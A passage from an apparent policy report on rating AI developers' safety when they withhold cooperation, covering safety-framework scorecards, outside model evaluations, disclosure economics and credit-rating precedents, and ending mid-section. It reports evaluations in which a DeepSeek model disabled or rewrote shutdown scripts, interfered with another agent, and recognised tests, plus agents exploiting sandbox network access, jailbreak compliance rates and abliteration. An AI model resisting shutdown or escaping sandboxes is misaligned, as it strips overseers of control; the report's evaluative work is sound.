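SaferAI also rates what companies publish, but it looks only at their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, such as whether the company states in its framework how much risk it will accept. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who in the company is responsible.

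A framework gets 0% for a criterion it does not mention, and from 10% for a bare mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Vague wording lowers the score, so a company that "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that commits to it. The raters publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so companies and readers can dispute them.

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI takes its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. A company that matched the best current framework on each criterion would score 51%.

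Seven of the 12 companies got 0% for involving internal auditors, though some may have auditors that their frameworks do not mention. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong practices and a thin framework could score below one with weak practices and a detailed framework. They respond that companies should publish their commitments so that outsiders can hold them to account. That is a good reason to mark down the framework, but it does not help a reader who wants to know what the company does.

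The opposite problem is that companies may not keep their commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. xAI's framework score also rose without much reason for reassurance. It scored 5% for identifying risks in a July 2025 Future of Life Institute grading sheet, whose criteria match SaferAI's, and 22% in SaferAI's later paper. Between the two gradings, xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version that dropped the draft's specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 had already exceeded those limits in tests of hacking ability.

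SaferAI's treatment of companies without a framework is harder to defend than its treatment of missing provisions. Stelling and colleagues name eight such companies in a footnote but do not score them. Six of them, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never made that promise. Cohere therefore comes last with 8%, although it kept the promise that Mistral broke. If SaferAI applied its rule for missing provisions to missing frameworks, Mistral would get 0% on every criterion and rank below Cohere.

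SaferAI used to include such companies. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers. According to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, SaferAI's own account, it graded companies out of 5 and found none with strong risk management. TIME's article on the results, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, lists Mistral among the companies with "very weak" risk management and reports a grade of 0 for xAI. SaferAI later narrowed its sources to frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and might have gained an unfair advantage. The change may well have made comparisons fairer among companies with frameworks, but it also let Mistral avoid a bad score.

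Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also contributed to one of the frameworks it rated, the AI company G42's, which came third with 24%. G42's score may be fair, but SaferAI's advice could have helped it meet criteria that other companies had to work out for themselves.

SaferAI first released scores on the 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and the paper followed in December. Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

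### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch rates companies on more than their frameworks and includes companies that have not published one. Its scorecard, redone from scratch in May 2025, lists actions that companies could take to make AI safer and scores seven companies on them: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

Considering evidence beyond a company's safety framework can change its ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on some points. AI Lab Watch's scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company with a good framework but little other safety work to show will do better with SaferAI than with AI Lab Watch.

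In July 2025, DeepSeek and Meta each scored 0% for planning and 0% for sharing information about risks. OpenAI also scored 0% for planning but 32% for sharing information, so a company that shares some information can still get a 0%. The scores are more than a year old, and Meta has since published much more about its testing.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman writes that he doesn't "feel great about" the numbers and mostly sees the scorecard as a collection of information, though he thinks the numbers are better than any existing substitute. Readers can click on a score for more detail. They need to do this for a company like DeepSeek, because a 0% may only reflect missing evidence.

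## What can outsiders learn about a model without the developer's help?

Outsiders can learn a lot about how a released model behaves, especially if its weights are open, but much less about what the developer did before releasing it. If a company doesn't answer a rater's questions, the rater can still use the company's own documents, reports that some laws require, tests of the public product or downloaded weights, and information from courts, journalists and whistleblowers.

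### The developer's own documents

System cards, technical reports and safety frameworks are usually the main public record of what a developer tested before release. They show what the developer claimed and when, so outsiders can later compare those claims with its conduct. They don't show that the claims are true, and the developer chooses what to include.

Accurate results can still mislead if the company chooses which ones to publish. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so DeepSeek most likely reported benchmarks that suited its model rather than making up results.

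Some companies publish unflattering details. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville looked at what Chinese developers' technical papers disclose about safety incidents. The papers describe AI agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes (closed-off test environments) allowed, and sometimes crashing the company's own systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming anyone else's systems. Readers can't tell whether such incidents never happened or the companies left them out.

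Developers can also remove public documents, so a rater has to save a copy of any page it may want to cite later. Z.ai, for example, removed a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. Colville reports that Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

### Reports that the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially changed model. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. Another law firm, ZwillGen, puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue and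 notes that a system card can serve as the report.

New York's RAISE Act also asks about third-party evaluation, but it takes effect only in January 2027.

These duties give large developers a legal reason to mention outside evaluators, so if a developer's report doesn't mention any, a reader has better grounds than before to conclude that there were none. But "extent" is vague, so a company might name an evaluator without saying how many days the evaluator had, which version of the model it tested or what it found.

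SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the framework must assess catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, which outsiders can't observe. The developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and finds that it matches them only partly or vaguely.

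The additional duties don't apply to smaller companies. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), so it would not have counted as a large developer that year even if the rest of the law applied to it. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to their own authorities, but Colville notes that they don't have to tell the public.

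### Tests through the public product

An independent group can learn a lot about a released model with an ordinary account. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing company, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 model through DeepSeek's public API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun said DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing power or special access.

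Fangcun found that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. It did so in 2% of tests when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Evaluators who have the developer's help also face this problem.

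Testing only the public product has other limits. A developer can surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If a request fails, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. The developer can also change the model or the filters later, and then nobody outside can repeat the test.

### Tests on open weights

Researchers who download a model's weights avoid most of these problems. They can run the model without the developer's filters, keep the same version for as long as they like, and let others repeat their tests. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive says that outsiders can scrutinize open-weight models more than closed ones. This is correct, though it favors China's leading developers, which mostly release open weights, and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.

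Open weights also let researchers approximate a helpful-only model. They can retrain the model to stop refusing, or use abliteration, a technique that edits the weights to remove refusals. The approximation is rough because either method may also damage the model's skills.

Tests of the weights may not show how the developer's own service behaves, because the service may have additional filters. CAISI warned in its GLM-5.2 report that tests through the companies' APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards. Testing the service is the better way to learn what an ordinary customer will experience, but tests of the weights better show what a determined criminal could do.

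Even a tester who has the weights may not find every problem. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Some of the evidence may be in the report's classified annex, which the public can't check. But testers can miss problems in any model, because they see how it behaves only in the situations they thought to try.

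### Courts, journalists and whistleblowers

Court files, press reports and whistleblower disclosures can reveal what people inside a company knew and decided, which can't be learned by testing a model. These sources may include e-mails, testimony or internal test results that the company never meant to publish.

Raters can't get court files or news reports on demand. Court files exist only if someone sues, often arrive years after the event, and deal mainly with the matter in dispute. Journalists may rely on sources they can't name, so a rater has to trust their judgement. Journalists also pay more attention to famous companies, so a lack of bad press is weaker evidence in favour of a little-known developer.

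Whistleblowers can lose their jobs. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that SB 53 gives them some protection. Colville writes that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy.

### What remains hidden

None of these sources reliably answers the following questions unless the developer, or someone inside it, provides the information:

- What can the model do without its safeguards? If the model is closed, outsiders can test only the guarded product, so a failed attempt at a dangerous task doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.
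- How did earlier checkpoints behave? A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. Suppose an early checkpoint cheated on tests and the released model doesn't. Training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to hide it. An evaluator would want to compare the two versions, but the public usually gets only the last one.
- What happened during internal use? Staff may use a model for months before release, with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some incidents involving their agents in 2026, but other companies may have had incidents that they kept quiet about.
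- How did the developer design the safeguards? An outsider can count refusals, but can't see which attacks the designers considered or how often the company's monitoring misses one.
- What did the company know when it decided to release the model? It may have found a problem and released the model anyway, or never have looked for one.

The last question matters most for a rating of companies. Suppose two developers release equally safe models, one after three months of careful testing and the other after none. Every test of the released models would give the same result for both, although the second developer was just lucky and its next model may be less safe.

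For the same reason, a good test after release doesn't replace one before it. It can show that the model is dangerous, but not whether the developer would have delayed the release if it had known. The results also come after people have started using the model. Fangcun finished its tests only eight days after the release of V4.1 Flash-1017, but it reported that the model was already the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, and had processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (units of text) there in its first week.

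### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's newest evaluation devoted to a DeepSeek model shows how much a well-equipped outsider can do. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, which has open weights, on servers it rented instead of through DeepSeek's API. It published the results on 1 May.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's model used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Two used non-public questions, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on them. One of these was PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

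| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% (estimate from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from research on school exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving easier ones. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving each domain equal weight.

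On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI shows a widening gap between the US and China while an independent index shows a steady one. The suspicion is reasonable, given that when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the US commerce secretary used the announcement to call relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which doesn't suit that agenda. Because V4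 Pro's weights are open, anyone who doubts the results can rerun the public benchmarks.

The May evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it helps assess how much harm the model could do but not how well its safeguards work. The 2025 evaluation tested safeguards, but on older models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

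CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included V4 Pro for comparison and filled some of the gaps. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not try to remove any model's refusal training, even when it had the weights and could have tried. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the open models.

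DeepSeek has since paid for an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers a later version of the model and came out in November, about three months after the date in the model's name. According to Concordia, DeepSeek had no say in the findings. Unlike CAISI's evaluations, this one shows that DeepSeek is willing to commission outside testing. But a report published months after release is not evidence that the evaluator had access before deployment. Concordia also tested the model through an API, without access to its internals, much as Fangcun did without DeepSeek's help.

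Together, these evaluations answer some safety questions about the V4 Pro models and leave others open:

| Question | CAISI's evaluation in May | Later evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| How good is it at hacking? | Well behind the best American models | Concordia AI: can help find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on its own |
| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Open | CAISI: answers sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 |
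| Do its safeguards withstand attack? | Open | Concordia AI: safety scores fall by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreaks that adapt to the model |
| Does it allow people to shut it down? | Open | Concordia AI: rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, but often recognised the tests |
| What could it do without its training to refuse? | Open | Open, though anyone with the weights could investigate |
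| What did DeepSeek test before release, and what did it find? | Open | Open |
| Who could have stopped the release? | Open | Open |

Outsiders could answer the first five questions with enough time and computing power. The last two are about the company, and more testing of the model won't answer them.

### A closed model

xAI, which also left the Future of Life Institute's survey unanswered, presents outsiders with a harder problem because its current Grok models are closed. They can test Grok as customers, but can't download it, take off its filters or keep an old version for comparison. For what Grok 4.1 could do with its safeguards removed, the public has only xAI's own system card.

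The US government may know more. In May, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI test models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreement doesn't show whether CAISI tested any particular Grok model, but xAI was willing to work with a government evaluator in the same weeks that it left the institute's survey unanswered.

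With the developers' cooperation, CAISI measured the capabilities of three closed American models for its GLM-5.2 report with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, which members of the public can't do. It didn't need that help from Z.ai or DeepSeek, whose models have open weights. When a developer says nothing, outsiders can therefore still learn much more about its model's capabilities if the weights are open.

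### Terms of use and protection for researchers

Developers can also penalise researchers for testing a closed model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for independent safety research. For example, the companies' terms didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to national security. Researchers who did so risked losing their accounts or being sued. Many of these companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

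Restrictive terms of service can distort a rating based on public information. If researchers avoid a company's model because they fear a ban, that model will have fewer published faults than an equally flawed model from a more welcoming company. A rater who counts published faults would then reward the first company for its restrictive terms.

Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbour that would protect researchers from bans and lawsuits if they test models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection through companies' promises, established rules for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. Someone trying to misuse a model could also claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour has to define good faith, for example by requiring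 researchers to report dangerous flaws privately first.

The United States does not appear to have adopted any general legal protection of this kind by late 2026. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't stop a company from banning an outside researcher who breaks its terms. Researchers who test closed models therefore still depend on each company's policy. Those who download open weights mostly avoid the problem, because they don't need an account that the developer can close.

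## In theory, when is refusal a sign of bad news?

According to the unravelling argument in economics, sellers who know how good their products are will all disclose it, except the worst one, if four conditions hold: disclosure is free, buyers can check it, buyers know that the seller has the information, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. These conditions rarely all hold for AI developers, so a refusal is weaker evidence of bad news than the argument implies.

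### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty.

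The reasoning in this example holds even if the buyers have no experience with the seller and the seller has no competitors. In principle, a reader could therefore apply it to a single AI developer.

Suppose that five firms have safety practices of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Readers know these values but not which firm has which. Each firm wants readers to think as well of it as possible and can prove its quality for free. If all five are silent, readers assume that each has the average quality, 3. Firm 5 can do better by disclosing, which lowers the average of the rest to 2.5. Firm 4 then does better by disclosing too, followed by firms 3 and 2 for the same reason, until only firm 1 is silent.

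| Firms still silent | Quality that readers assume | What the best silent firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Firm 5 discloses |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Firm 4 discloses |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Firm 3 discloses |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Firm 2 discloses |
| 1 | 1 | Firm 1 gains nothing by disclosing |

The firms don't have to take turns. Each can work out the sequence in advance, so all but the worst may disclose at once.

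Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any data the salesman withholds is unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a system card reports only a handful of benchmark results, a reader could likewise assume that the unreported results are no better than the worst one shown. DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro, for example, probably featured the benchmarks that suited the model.

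### When disclosure has a cost

Grossman warned that the result does not hold if disclosure is costly. The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia modelled this case in 1983. In his model, a manager has information about what a firm is worth and decides whether to release it, knowing that the share price will respond. Zhu's lecture slides on the model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, explain that the manager releases information above a certain threshold of quality and withholds the rest. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) notes that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold.

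The five firms show why. Let disclosure cost *c*, in the same units as quality. If firms 1 to *k* are silent, their average quality is (*k* + 1)/2. The best of them, firm *k*, gains by disclosing only if *k* − *c* is greater than (*k* + 1)/2, which means that *c* must be less than (*k* − 1)/2. If the firms decide in order from the best down, the unravelling stops at the following points:

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that stay silent | Their average quality |
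|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| Above 2 | All five | 3 |

At a cost of 1.75, firm 4 stays silent even though it is the second best of the five, so a reader who took silence as proof of the worst quality would badly misjudge it. Silence is still mildly bad news, because the silent firms have an average quality of 2.5, compared with 3 for all five. A reader learns nothing from silence only when the cost is so high that even the best firm stays silent.

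Letting an outsider test an unreleased model takes staff time, may delay the release and could leak trade secrets. Answering a questionnaire is much less of a burden, so a developer has a better excuse for refusing access than for ignoring a rater's e-mail.

A firm also has less reason to disclose when it gains less from a good reputation. In the example, the firm gains one point for each extra point of quality that readers believe it has. If its customers care only half as much, a cost of 0.6 deters it as much as a cost of 1.2 did before. A developer whose customers never look at safety ratings may stay silent even if it would get a good grade.

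The cost in the table is the same for every firm, which may be unrealistic for AI developers. The most careful developer might also have the most valuable secrets to protect. If costs are much higher for strong developers than for weak ones, the strong developers could refuse more often, and a refusal would then be good news.

Disclosure costs can also change over time. Zhu points out that a falling cost lowers the threshold for disclosure, which might help explain why some firms report their figures late. Likewise, a developer with no bad result to hide could refuse access before release and grant it afterwards, when there is less left to leak.

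Richardson also cites Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. On this reasoning, silence about a standard test with a clear score is a worse sign than silence about something hard to measure, such as whether staff feel free to raise concerns.

### Claims that readers can't check

A buyer can check a seller's claim about a diamond's weight by weighing it. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that it tests its models rigorously is more like the doctor's claim. A careless developer can say the same thing, so a careful one gains little by saying it, and readers can infer little when a developer doesn't.

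An outside evaluator who has tested the model can confirm or contradict some of these claims by the developer. This is a reason to take a refusal of access more seriously than a missing paragraph in a safety policy, although access is also more burdensome to provide, which is a reason to take its refusal less seriously.

Grossman suggests warranties for cases where nobody can check quality before a sale. A lawyer who charges much less after losing a case doesn't need to prove skill in advance, and clients can be suspicious of a lawyer who won't offer such terms. A developer could similarly promise to pay for harm its model causes. The promise would be worth less for catastrophic risks, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

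### Firms that may have nothing to disclose

Unravelling also requires readers to know that a silent firm is withholding something. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes this to an extreme, since the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In practice, a developer may be silent because it has no test results.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In his explanation, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

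Suppose there are now ten firms, two of each quality from 1 to 5. In each pair, one firm has tested itself and knows its quality, and the other has not. Disclosure is free, but an untested firm has nothing to disclose. The tested firms of quality 3, 4 and 5 disclose. The five untested firms, whose qualities add up to 15, stay silent, as do the tested firms of quality 1 and 2. The average quality of these seven silent firms is 18/7, or about 2.57.

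No firm has a reason to change its decision. The tested firm of quality 3 would lose by going silent, and the tested firms of quality 1 and 2 would lose by disclosing. A silent firm could be hiding the worst possible result, or it could be an untested firm of quality 5.

Tests can also fail to give a clear answer, as a seller's test occasionally does in an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. The seller announces good results and is silent about bad ones, so buyers who hear nothing can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive, and they rate a bad product somewhat too highly.

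Independent evidence can weaken the excuse. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. A manager may then release information he had been withholding, because it is less bad than what investors now fear.

Suppose outside tests show that one of the seven silent firms has quality 1 or 2, but not which. Readers now value it at about 1.5 instead of 2.57. If the firm has tested itself and knows that its quality is 2, it gains by disclosing the result, but disclosure also proves that it had the result all along. If it still says nothing, readers can infer that it either has no result or has one that would lower their estimate further.

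How believable the excuse of having nothing to report is depends on the developer and the question. A small developer might have nothing to report, but a large developer that SB 53 requires to assess catastrophic risks can't plausibly say so. The excuse also isn't believable for some questions, such as whether a developer has commissioned outside tests, because any developer knows the answer.

Grossman notes that when only a few specific facts matter, a buyer can ask for them. A developer's silence is therefore stronger evidence of bad news after a direct question than when nobody has asked. That evidence is weaker if nobody at the company read the e-mail containing the question.

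### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Even when firms know their quality and can prove it for free, unravelling stops early if readers think too well of silent firms. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with a simple two-player game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the sender's disclosure or silence. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs, to compare their expectations with their actions.

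Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders who kept quiet were often making a sensible choice.

Suppose that readers of the original five firms have such trust and always value a silent firm at 2.5, whatever they see the others do. Firms 3, 4 and 5 disclose, while firms 1 and 2 stay silent. The silent firms' real average is 1.5, so readers overrate them by one point on average. Unravelling has failed, but silence is still very bad news, and a reader who understands the game should be more suspicious of silent firms than other readers are.

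If disclosure costs between 0.5 and 1, the same two firms stay silent. Someone who sees only that firms 1 and 2 are silent can't tell whether the reason is cost or trusting readers, but the right estimate for a silent firm is 1.5 either way.

Buyers can also ignore disclosure. Milgrom notes that if a buyer decides to ignore whatever the salesman reports, the salesman has no reason to report anything useful. He considers it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information at hand. Ignoring it is more plausible for a busy customer choosing a chatbot, who may never open a system card.

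The laboratory result probably overstates how well readers of AI ratings would interpret silence, because players who get feedback soon learn what silence usually hides. Someone who trusts a silent AI developer may wait years for feedback, and may never get it if the model causes no visible harm. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

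### How much a refusal should change an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far to revise an estimate after new evidence. Let W mean that a developer has weak safety practices, S that it has strong ones, and R that it refuses outside evaluation. Then:

P(W | R) = P(R | W) × P(W) / [P(R | W) × P(W) + P(R | S) × P(S)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of developers are weak, and that 60% of the weak ones and 30% of the strong ones refuse. Out of 100 developers, 24 of the 40 weak ones and 18 of the 60 strong ones refuse. The probability that a developer is weak given that it refused, P(W | R), is therefore 24/42, or 57%. This is higher than the 40% for all developers, but 43% of the developers that refused are strong.

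Now suppose that a rule unrelated to safety bars half of the weak developers and half of the strong ones from giving access. The others behave as before. Refusal rates rise to 80% for weak developers and 65% for strong ones, so 32 weak and 39 strong developers refuse. The probability that a refusing developer is weak falls to 32/71, or 45%, barely above the reader's initial 40%.

It helps to know which developers the rule covers:

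| What the reader knows about a developer that refused | Weak developers that fit | Strong developers that fit | Probability that it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule may or may not cover it | 32 | 39 | 45% |
| The rule covers it | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| The rule does not cover it | 12 | 9 | 57% |

For a developer under the rule, refusal is no reason to change the estimate. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral because it is equally likely at every level of quality.

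The rule does not affect what a reader can infer from cooperation. Without it, 16 weak and 42 strong developers give access, so 28% of those that cooperate are weak. With it, 8 weak and 21 strong developers give access, so the share is still 28%. A bar on access makes refusals less informative, but strong developers are still more likely than weak ones to give access.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of weakness after a refusal equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of weak developers' refusal rate to strong developers'. In the first example, odds of 2 to 3 times a ratio of 2 (60% over 30%) give 4 to 3, or 57%. A refusal is therefore evidence of weakness only to the extent that weak developers refuse more often than strong ones. How common refusal is doesn't matter by itself. If 95% of weak developers and 90% of strong ones refuse, a refusal raises the probability of weakness only from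 40% to 41%. If 30% of weak developers and 60% of strong ones refuse, it lowers the probability to 25%.

To apply the rule to real developers, a reader has to estimate both refusal rates, and reasonable people may disagree about them. If one person thinks strong developers refuse 50% of the time and another thinks 30%, the first will put the chance that a refusing developer is weak at 44% and the second at 57%. Writing the figures down at least shows where they disagree.

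A rater can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a developer ignores a rater's survey and also refuses an evaluator, and each is twice as likely from a weak developer as from a strong one. If the two decisions are independent for developers of the same strength, the odds that the developer is weak become 8 to 3, or 73%. But if both decisions come from a single policy of not dealing with outsiders, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 57%.

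### Developers that have not tested

A developer that has run no tests can be silent without hiding a result. In the example with ten firms, the untested firms were as good on average as the tested ones, as if chance had decided which firms had results. Real developers choose whether to test, and those that choose not to may well be less careful in other ways.

Silence becomes a much worse sign if the example is changed accordingly. Suppose the five untested firms have qualities 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The tested firm of quality 2 now prefers to disclose, because readers would otherwise take it for one of the careless firms. Six firms stay silent, and their average quality is about 1.67, compared with 2.57 in the original example. A reader is right to think poorly of the silent firms, even though five of the six have no result to hide.

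A developer with no results could also accept an evaluator's offer to produce some. In the original example, an untested firm that doesn't know its quality can expect an average score of 3 from a free public test, but readers value it at only 2.57 if it stays silent. So if it refuses, it probably either expects a bad result or would lose more from the test than it would gain. Unlike the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, who already know what they would disclose, a developer that gives an evaluator access takes a gamble, and a cautious one might refuse even if the odds are in its favour.

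A developer can also benefit from not knowing what its model can do. If it finds a dangerous capability, it may have to delay the release or explain later why it didn't. If it never tests for one, it can release on schedule and truthfully say that it knows of no problem. A rater who grades safety practices can fairly mark a developer down for not testing, even if the model turns out to be harmless, as long as the rater has evidence of this beyond the developer's silence.

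## What have other fields learned from rating organisations that would not cooperate?

Raters of borrowers, health insurers and hospitals have dealt with uncooperative organisations for decades, and researchers have compared some of these ratings with later results, such as loan defaults. In credit and health insurance, weaker organisations were less likely to cooperate. But some credit raters were too harsh on borrowers they knew little about, and a study of hospitals found no link between not cooperating and worse care after adjusting for differences such as size.

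### Unsolicited credit ratings

Most credit rating agencies charge the borrower for its rating, and the borrower usually lets the agency's analysts meet its managers and see confidential figures. An agency that issues an unsolicited rating gets no fee and often doesn't get this access.

Standard & Poor's used to add "pi", for "public information", to ratings based on published accounts and other public material, without in-depth meetings with management. Investors who saw the mark knew that the agency had less information than usual, but not whether the borrower had turned down a meeting.

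Poon (2003), in *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?*, compared solicited and unsolicited ratings for 265 firms in 15 countries that Standard & Poor's rated between 1998 and 2000. The unsolicited ratings were lower, but the firms that received them also had weaker finances. These weaker finances explained the gap except in Japan, where unsolicited ratings were still lower after Poon accounted for firms' main financial characteristics and the risk of lending to their country.

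The results for banks were less favourable to the agencies. *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Lower?* (Poon and Firth, 2005) looked at 1,060 bank ratings and again found that the unsolicited ones were lower. Those banks' weaker finances explained only part of the gap.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gap. The low ratings may be deserved because of self-selection, with strong borrowers asking for ratings because they expect good ones and weak borrowers not asking. Agencies may also be cautious, choosing a lower grade when they can't see a borrower's confidential figures. Or they may give low ratings to press borrowers into paying for a full one. The US Justice Department investigated this last possibility in the 1990s and dropped the case after three years.

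### Testing the explanations against later events

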